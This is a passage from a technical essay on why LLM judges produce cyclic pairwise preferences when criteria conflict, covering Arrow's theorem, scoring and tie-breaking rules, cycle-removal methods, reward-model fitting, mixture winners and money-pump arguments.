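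Reasoning had a larger effect, doubling the number of strict cycles even though more verdicts were the same in both orders. Xu and colleagues think that reasoning brings out the judge's own criteria, which may conflict with the checklist. Part of the increase could also come from how they average preferences. Reasoning tends to push a judge's probabilities close to 0 or 1, so if its verdicts in the two orders disagree, the probabilities average to about one half. With the tie band this counts as a tie, and without it a tiny difference in the probabilities decides the winner.

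Other tests also found that reasoning makes verdicts less dependent on order. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, the 4-billion-parameter model gave the same verdict in both orders 83 per cent of the time without reasoning and 91 per cent with it. Feng and colleagues found that both instability and ranking violations fell when they increased the reasoning effort of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI.

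The effect on cycles is less clear. Feng and colleagues also compared prompts that asked for an explanation before the verdict with prompts that asked for the verdict alone. On the hard set, dropping the explanation raised Gemini-2.5-Pro's remainder from 0.33 to 0.58 but lowered that of Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model, from 0.26 to 0.06. Explanations therefore don't affect consistency between pairs in the same way for every judge.

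The counts for prompts that allowed ties can include inconsistent ties as well as cycles. When the judge can declare a tie, its average preference can be exactly one half, so the last column includes cases where A beats B, B beats C, and A ties with C. The rise from 47 to 92 may therefore consist mostly of inconsistent ties. With the tie band, allowing ties lowered the count from 153 to 144 without a checklist and raised it from 177 to 193 with one. These results can't show whether allowing ties makes strict cycles more or less common.

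### Noise, ties and neighbouring answers

A developer who wants to rule out cycles has to turn the criteria into one score per answer, because putting a rubric in the prompt isn't enough. The judge's scores may still be wrong, and whether they rule out cycles depends on how the developer stores and compares them.

Noise causes cycles only if the judge rescores answers for each comparison. Suppose the true totals for B, C and A are 22, 21 and 20, and each total the judge gives has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. If the judge scores each answer once, C will score higher than B about 24 per cent of the time, but the results can't form a cycle. If it rescores both answers for every pair, the three results will form a cycle about 10 per cent of the time. Reusing stored scores prevents these cycles but doesn't make the scores more accurate.

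Xu and colleagues warn that converting separate scores into pairwise verdicts may introduce new inconsistencies, depending on how fine the scale is and how consistently the judge uses it. If each answer has one stored score and only equal scores count as ties, the verdicts will be consistent, because "greater than" and "equal to" are both transitive. Inconsistencies can appear if the judge scores the answers again or the developer treats small differences as ties.

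Coarse scales make ties common. If two answers each have an independent 80 per cent chance of passing each of five criteria, they pass the same number 32 per cent of the time. With a 95 per cent chance, they tie 64 per cent of the time. A checklist is therefore least useful for comparing several very good answers, which are also the most likely to produce cycles in pairwise judging. Unequal weights can separate answers that fail different items, but not answers that pass everything.

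Feng and colleagues found signs of this problem when they compared separate scores with pairwise verdicts. Each judge scored every answer twice, and they checked whether the answer with the higher average score also won the pairwise comparison. For GPT-5-Chat, the two methods agreed on 78 per cent of pairs in the easy set and 42 per cent in the hard set. The other judges had lower rates on the hard set, the lowest being 20 per cent. Two unrelated methods that always named a winner would agree about half the time, so rates this low suggest that many of the scores were tied.

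The way a developer breaks ties can bring cycles back. Suppose three answers each pass four of the five criteria, and the developer uses a pairwise judge to choose between answers with equal totals. The judge then decides all three pairs, and its verdicts may form a cycle. This can happen only among answers with the same total, because an answer with more passes always beats one with fewer. Breaking ties by a fixed property of each answer, such as its length, avoids the problem.

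A judge's scores can also depend on the other answers in the prompt. Suppose the judge sees two answers at a time and scores each on all three criteria. Next to B's digression, A might look more concise than usual and score 9 instead of 8, while B might score 5 instead of 7. A would then beat B 21 to 20. If the usual scores applied in the other two comparisons, B would beat C 22 to 21 and C would beat A 21 to 20, completing the cycle.

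Schmidt and colleagues had to deal with this influence because their judge read ten documents at a time, although it was told to rate each one separately. They put each document in several groups, first at random and later with documents of similar quality, and combined the results. A document that looked thorough beside short ones would therefore also be judged beside longer ones.

Scoring each answer in its own prompt keeps the other answers from influencing its score. Scoring all the answers in one prompt allows that influence, but it still prevents cycles if the developer uses that single set of scores for every comparison.

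## Removing the cycles and what each remedy gives up

Giving each answer one stored score prevents cycles, but the developer must then decide how to combine several criteria into one number. If the only information is how each criterion ranks the answers, no method is fully satisfactory. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved this for voters in 1950, and his proof also applies to criteria.

### Arrow's theorem for criteria

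Arrow's theorem concerns rules that turn a ranking from each criterion into an overall result. It lists five conditions a developer might want such a rule to meet.

- **Unrestricted domain:** the rule works for every possible combination of rankings.
- **Social ordering:** the result is always a ranking of all the answers, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- **Weak Pareto:** if every criterion puts one answer above another, the result does too.
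- **Non-dictatorship:** no single criterion settles every pair on which it has a preference.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** the result for two answers depends only on how each criterion orders those two.

With at least three answers and two criteria, no rule meets all five.

A special case with three criteria shows why. Suppose the rule treats all criteria alike and all answers alike. By independence, it must resolve every two-to-one split the same way, whether for the majority, for the minority, or as a tie. Every pair in the wool jumper example splits two to one, so following the majority produces a cycle and following the minority produces the reverse cycle. Treating every split as a tie fails when the criteria rank the answers A, B, C; A, C, B; and C, A, B. A would tie with C and C with B, so A should tie with B, but A must beat B because it is ahead on all three criteria.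 Arrow's theorem is stronger because it also covers rules that favour some criteria over others.

Each way of avoiding a cycle gives up at least one condition or uses more than rankings.

| Rule | What it gives up |
|---|---|
| Criterion majority | Social ordering, because it can cycle |
| Always follow correctness | Non-dictatorship |
| Average ranks | Independence |
| Withhold a verdict when criteria conflict | Social ordering, because some pairs stay undecided |
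| Criterion majority, for single-peaked rankings only | Unrestricted domain |
| Weighted sum | The restriction to rankings |

The theorem implies that every rule of this kind fails for some combination of rankings, not that cycles are common. Gordienko and colleagues argue that unrestricted domain is an unreasonable demand on benchmarks, because metrics behave in systematic ways. They prove, for example, that majority voting among metrics gives a consistent ranking if no two metrics disagree about more than one pair of models. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, Arrow wanted a rule that people could choose before knowing anyone's preferences. A developer who writes a rubric before seeing any answers similarly has to choose a rule without knowing how the criteria will rank them.

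### Scores, scales and weights

Arrow used only rankings because he saw no sense in adding one person's utility to another's. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Amartya Sen concluded from Arrow's theorem that social decisions need richer information than rankings. For a judge, that would be marks that mean the same thing across criteria, and weights that set how many marks of concision make up for one mark of correctness.

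A weighted sum with such marks breaks the independence condition, but harmlessly. In the jumper example, B beats A by 22 to 20. If B had 6 for correctness instead of 9, each criterion would still rank A and B in the same order, but A would win by 20 to 19. The result would change because B's advice would be worse, which a rule based on rankings can't take into account.

A common scale is the harder requirement to meet. Suppose a second judge agrees with the first but doubles the helpfulness marks, to 18, 12 and 10. The totals become 29 for A, 28 for B and 26 for C, so A moves from last to first. The stated weights are still equal, but doubling the spread of the helpfulness marks has the same effect as doubling their weight.

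A developer might try to fix this by rescaling each criterion so that the worst answer gets 0 and the best gets 1. The original marks then give totals of 1.67 for C, 1.50 for A and 1.25 for B. But adding a useless answer with marks of 1, 3 and 1 widens the range on helpfulness and concision, and the totals become 2.38 for B, 2.17 for C and 1.88 for A. The order changes from C, A, B to B, C, A, even though those three answers are the same as before.

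Ranking by grades requires weaker assumptions than a weighted sum. If a 7 means "good" on every criterion, the developer can rank answers by their middle mark without knowing whether the step from 7 to 8 is as large as the step from 3 to 4. Each answer gets one grade, so the ranking has no cycles. In the jumper example, A's middle mark is 8 and the others' is 7. A comes first even though its advice would ruin the jumper, because the middle mark doesn't depend on how bad the lowest one is.

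### Average ranks

Averaging each answer's ranks needs no common scale, and it can't produce a cycle within a fixed set of answers because each answer has one average. The three answers about the jumper each come first, second and third once, so they tie with an average rank of 2. Adding A2, the careless copy that is worse than A on every criterion, breaks the tie.

| | Helpfulness | Correctness | Concision | Average rank |
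|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2.00 |
| Answer C | 4 | 2 | 1 | 2.33 |
| Answer B | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2.67 |
| Answer A2 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 3.00 |

A now wins because A2 pushes B or C down a place on some criteria but never pushes A down. A slightly worse copy of B would have made B win instead. Whoever supplies the answers can therefore influence the result by adding one that nobody would choose.

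Gordienko and colleagues found that this happens with real models. On HELM MMLU's questions about world history, they ranked the 15 most accurate models with complete data by their average rank on accuracy, response time and output length. Claude-3-Opus came third and GPT-3.5 fifth. They then added Llama-2, which was less accurate than all 15. Claude-3-Opus dropped to fifth, behind GPT-3.5. Llama-2 was faster than Claude-3-Opus but slower than GPT-3.5, so adding it lowered only Claude-3-Opus's rank on response time. The researchers found reversals of this kind in 44 of the 57 subjects and cycles in 51.

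Developers also have to rank all the answers together. If they rank each pair separately, the answer with the better average rank is the one that wins on more criteria, and the cycle returns.

### Withholding a verdict

A judge can also leave a pair undecided when the rubric doesn't settle it. Pan and colleagues propose a general rule for this, based on a method from decision analysis called robust ordinal regression. The developer specifies a set of admissible weights instead of a single weight for each criterion. If answer X leads answer Y by d₁, d₂, …, dₙ on the n criteria, a program finds the smallest and largest values of

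w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + wₙdₙ

that any admissible weights can give. X wins if even the smallest value is positive, Y wins if even the largest is negative, and otherwise there is no verdict.

For the jumper answers, suppose each of the three weights must be at least 0.3. The extreme values occur when one criterion has a weight of 0.4 and the others 0.3, so only three weightings need checking.

| Pair | Smallest lead | Largest lead | Verdict |
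|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | −1.2 | −0.3 | B wins |
| B over C | +0.1 | +0.5 | B wins |
| C over A | −0.1 | +0.7 | Undecided |

The developer learns that B is best without choosing exact weights. If the minimum weight is 0.2 instead, all three pairs are undecided. If all positive weights are allowed, an answer wins only when it is ahead on at least one criterion and behind on none, the rule the judges in TradeoffBench had to follow.

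These verdicts can't form a cycle, because if every admissible weighting puts X above Y and Y above Z, every one also puts X above Z. But the undecided pairs shouldn't be recorded as ties. If all positive weights are admissible, A beats A2, but B is undecided against both. Calling those undecided pairs ties would make A and A2 equal to B but not to each other.

If a developer needs a winner, Pan and colleagues recommend openly narrowing the set of weights and recording the extra assumption. They tested this on HUMAINE, a dataset in which people scored answers on several criteria and gave an overall preference. Declaring partial trade-offs decided 2.5 percentage points more pairs than requiring the winning answer to be better on at least one criterion and worse on none. The verdicts on these additional pairs differed from the person's overall preference 3.9 per cent of the time, compared with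 0.9 per cent for the pairs that needed no trade-off.

The criterion scores mattered much more in their other test, which used MultiPref, another set of human ratings. Verdicts based on a person's own scores disagreed with that person's overall choice in 0.6 per cent of cases, while verdicts based on other raters' average scores disagreed with it in 28.8 per cent of the same comparisons. So a careful rule for conflicts can't make up for scores that the intended user would dispute.

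A shortlist is a milder form of withholding. Gordienko and colleagues suggest first checking whether one option beats all the others, even if the rest form a cycle. If none does, the developer shortlists the smallest group whose members all beat everything outside it. Of the 40 OpenML datasets without a consistent majority ranking, 21 still had one method that beat all the others, and 18 of the other 19 had a shortlist smaller than the full set. The shortlist for the three jumper answers contains all three, so the developer still needs another reason to pick one.

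### Repairing the verdicts afterwards

Some methods let the judge produce cycles and then remove them. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe one such method, PGED, in *Towards Acyclic Preference Evaluation of Language Models via Multiple Evaluators*. An earlier version, *Language Model Preference Evaluation with Multiple Weak Evaluators* (2024), gives the steps.

1. Several judges compare every pair of answers. For each judge, a program draws an arrow from the preferred answer to the other one, with a weight for the strength of the preference.
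2. The program adds the judges' arrows together.
3. It removes a set of arrows so that no cycles remain, keeping the total weight of the removed arrows as low as possible. Finding the best set is very slow for large numbers of answers, so the program uses an approximation.
4. It ranks each answer by how many others one can reach from it by following the remaining arrows.

The researchers had Qwen2-72B write ten answers to each question in five benchmarks and used different methods to choose one of the ten. The three small judges were Llama3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2-7B.

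| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Qwen2-72B without selection | 51.29 |
| Qwen2-72B as the judge | 53.07 |
| Qwen2-72B as the judge, cycles removed | 55.02 |
| Three small judges, counting votes | 53.73 |
| Three small judges, arrows added | 54.87 |
| Three small judges, arrows added, cycles removed | 56.05 |

Removing cycles improved the average by 1 to 2 points. This is reasonable evidence that many of the cycles contained mistakes, but four of the benchmarks use problems with definite answers, such as mathematics and programming, where correctness should decide nearly everything. The exception is AlpacaEval, where the small judges' score rose from 30.98 to 32.44. Part of the gain may also come from the ranking step. All the answers in a cycle can reach one another, so the same step would have ranked them arbitrarily if it was used in the version without removal.

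Hu and colleagues also prove that their method recovers the true preferences with a probability that approaches 1 as the number of judges grows. The proof assumes that the true preferences contain no cycle, and that each judge independently has the same probability, below one half, of reversing each preference. If the criteria really conflict, the first assumption fails. More judges would then make the cycle clearer, and step 3 would still have to delete one of the wins in it.

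In the jumper example, the three wins have equal support, so an arbitrary choice in the program determines which one it deletes and which jumper comes first. Deleting C's win over A gives the order A, B, C, deleting A's win over B gives B, C, A, and deleting B's win over C gives C, A, B. With unequal support, the program would delete the weakest win. That is a sensible compromise if someone needs a ranking, but no one can tell from the ranking which majority the program overruled. The method also breaks independence, since A's win over B might survive if C were absent.

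ELSPR, by Yu and colleagues, removes cycles from the data used to train a judge. For each question, a larger model, Qwen2.5-Max, compares answers from 14 models in pairs, seeing each pair in both orders. A program then finds groups of answers in which a chain of wins and ties leads from every answer to every other. It ranks the answers in each group by number of wins, treating equal numbers as ties, and discards every verdict that disagrees with the new ranking. This leaves about 80 per cent of the data.

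Judges trained on the filtered data were more consistent. The share of answers in an inconsistent group fell from 64.3 to 50.5 per cent, averaged over five training sets. Discarding a random fifth of the data had little effect by comparison, so the improvement didn't come from having fewer examples. These percentages are much higher than the cycle rates for triples because they count answers instead of triples, and a tie can put two answers in the same group. Some of the improvement may therefore come from fewer inconsistent ties.

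The filtered judges' agreement with human choices rose only slightly, from 66.5 to 67.1 per cent on average, and the gain for individual training sets ranged from zero to 1.2 points. If most of the discarded verdicts had been plain mistakes, one might expect a larger gain, although people often disagree about these answers too.

Yu and colleagues treat cycles as a sign of low-quality data, so their filter removes cycles even when they reflect a real conflict. Suppose the jumper answers were in the training set and the judge compared them by counting criteria. Each answer would have one win within the cycle, so the program would replace all three verdicts with ties and discard the originals. The new judge would then be trained without any example of this conflict. It would probably become more consistent by learning some other way to settle such cases that nobody had chosen.

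### Fitting one score to a cycle

A reward model hides the same conflict without discarding any data. Suppose three answers form a symmetric cycle, where each win has two-thirds support and each pair is compared equally often. A fitted Bradley–Terry model gives all three the same score, because the best fit makes each answer's expected wins match its actual wins, and all three have the same number of wins.

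The error is easy to miss during training because log loss, the usual measure of error, is 0.693 for a model that predicts an even split on every pair and would be 0.637 even for a model that gave the true probabilities. The three answers would also get equal rewards if A always beat B, B always beat C, and C always beat A, or if the answers were equally good and judges chose by tossing a coin, so someone who sees only the rewards can't tell strong conflict from indifference.

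With unequal weights, the fitted scores can reverse two of the three majority preferences and keep only the strongest. For example, weights of 0.45 for helpfulness, 0.45 for correctness and 0.10 for concision give supports of 0.55 for A over B, 0.90 for B over C and 0.55 for C over A. If each pair's win rates match its supports, the wins add up to 1.35 for B, 1.00 for A and 0.65 for C. The fitted scores are then about 0.5, 0 and −0.5, so the order is B, A, C, which keeps B over C but reverses A over B and C over A.

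Missing comparisons can matter even more. Suppose the training data for the symmetric cycle include A against B and B against C, but never C against A. The best-fitting reward model puts A above B and B above C by equal amounts, which fits the data perfectly. It then predicts that A beats C 80 per cent of the time, when in fact C would win two thirds of those comparisons.

A developer can detect the problem by keeping the original comparisons and checking how they differ from what the scores predict. The Hodge decomposition does this by splitting the margins into a ranking part and a cyclic part. For the symmetric cycle, the ranking part is zero.

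### Choosing a mixture of answers

Game theory offers a way to choose without deleting any of the wins. For any set of pairwise win rates, there is a random mixture of options, called a von Neumann winner, that wins at least half the time against every option. In the symmetric cycle, it picks A, B or C with equal probability. Against A, it scores one half when it picks A (a draw), one third when it picks B and two thirds when it picks C, for an average of one half.

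This mixture uses only the overall win rates. Bhatia, Pananjady and colleagues (2021), in *Preference learning along multiple criteria*, keep the criteria separate. For each pair of options they record one win rate per criterion. The developer then specifies a target set of acceptable results, for example "at least 40 per cent on comfort and at least 40 per cent on speed". The solution, which they call a Blackwell winner, is the mixture π that minimises

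the largest distance, over all opponents π′, between P(π, π′) and the target set.

Here P(π, π′) is the list of π's win rates against π′, one for each criterion.

For the jumper answers, suppose the target is a win rate of at least 1/2 on every criterion, and the distance from it is the largest shortfall on any criterion. Answer A always loses to B on correctness, so its shortfall is 1/2. B and C each always lose to another answer on some criterion, so their shortfalls are also 1/2. An equal mixture of the three has win rates against A of 1/6 on helpfulness, 5/6 on correctness and 1/2 on concision. Its largest shortfall against A is therefore 1/3, and the same is true against B and C. By symmetry, no other mixture does better, so mixing reduces the largest shortfall but can't eliminate it.

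Bhatia and colleagues prove that a target set can reproduce the result of any weighted combination of criteria, but some target sets give a result that no weights can reproduce. They tested the idea on a simulated self-driving car with five driving policies, A to E. Fifty people compared every pair of policies overall and on five criteria, such as predictability, speed and collision risk. Policy C won overall and under all nine sets of weights the researchers tried.

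The researchers had chosen two target sets before collecting the data, both favouring safer driving. The Blackwell winner for the second set was a mixture that used policy E 65 per cent of the time and policy C 31 per cent, switching between policies at random as the car drove. When 41 other people compared this mixture with policy C, 66 per cent preferred the mixture. For the first target set, 71 per cent preferred policy C to the mixture.

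This is modest evidence for the method. The result for the second mixture had a p-value of 0.03, which would not be significant at the usual 5 per cent level after correcting for the testing of two mixtures. The people's overall preferences also formed an approximate ranking of the five policies, so the experiment doesn't show how well mixtures work when preferences are cyclic.

A mixture can give a car's passenger a compromise, because the car can drive cautiously for one stretch and quickly for the next. But someone who asks about a jumper gets only one answer, and a third of users would get the advice that shrinks the wool. The developer also has to choose the target set, which involves much the same judgments as choosing weights. Bhatia and colleagues leave open whether that choice can be automated.

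### Whether cyclic preferences are mistakes

Philosophers have argued for decades about whether cyclic preferences are irrational. The best-known argument that they are is the money pump, which *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) sets out. Suppose you prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and you own A. You should be willing to trade A for C, then C for B, and then pay a small amount to trade B for A. You would then own A again but have less money, and the trader could repeat the process.

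*Money-Pump Arguments* illustrates this with a dean who offers you three job contracts and takes a bribe for each exchange. You would pay to get contract A back because it is more prestigious than B and pays only slightly less. This resembles the reasoning of a judge that ignores small differences on one criterion.

A judge can cause a similar loss. Suppose a program stores the best answer so far, keeps generating alternatives, and replaces the stored answer whenever the judge prefers a new one. If the alternatives include the three jumper answers, the program can go from A to C to B and back to A without settling on an answer, and each comparison costs money.

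Mongin (2012), in *The Extended Money Pump Argument*, splits the argument into two steps, from cyclic preferences to exploitation and from exploitation to irrationality, and notes that both are disputed. One objection to the first step is that people can see what is happening and refuse the next trade, or decide in advance to avoid trades that would leave them worse off. The program could likewise stop cycling by never returning to an answer it had rejected, but its final choice would then depend on where it started: B if it started with A, C if it started with B, and A if it started with C.

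Defenders of the argument reply that the lost money only illustrates a deeper problem. Even if nobody offers any trades, a person with cyclic preferences over A, B and C will prefer another option to whichever one they pick. This reply doesn't assume that anyone would keep paying, and it applies directly to a judge asked for the best of three answers.

The classic version of the argument also covers only cycles of strict preferences, as Mongin points out. It doesn't show that anything is wrong with a judge that ties A with B and B with C but prefers A to C, although he discusses an attempt to extend it to such cases by replacing the options with lotteries.

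On the other side, Edward (2022), in *Transitivity of preferences and well-known counterexamples*, collects four cases from the literature in which cyclic preferences seem rational. Cyclic preferences can also plausibly be rational when criteria conflict. Without an agreed rate for trading correctness against concision, a judge can't add up the marks, but it can still use them by choosing the answer that is ahead on most criteria. The resulting cycle shows that each answer is worse than another on two of the three criteria, so deleting one of the wins would make the record less accurate.

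But a judge that doesn't know the exchange rate between criteria has an equally good reason to withhold a verdict on whether A is better than B overall. Counting criteria assumes that a small lead on concision can cancel a large lead on correctness, which is itself a strong claim about how they trade off.

Much of the disagreement is about what the judge's verdict means. If "A beats B" means A is ahead on more criteria, a cycle contains no contradiction, because that relation isn't transitive. If it means A is the better answer overall, at least one of the three verdicts must be wrong, assuming "better overall" is transitive. A developer who uses the verdicts as training rewards needs the second meaning, because a reward gives each answer a single value.
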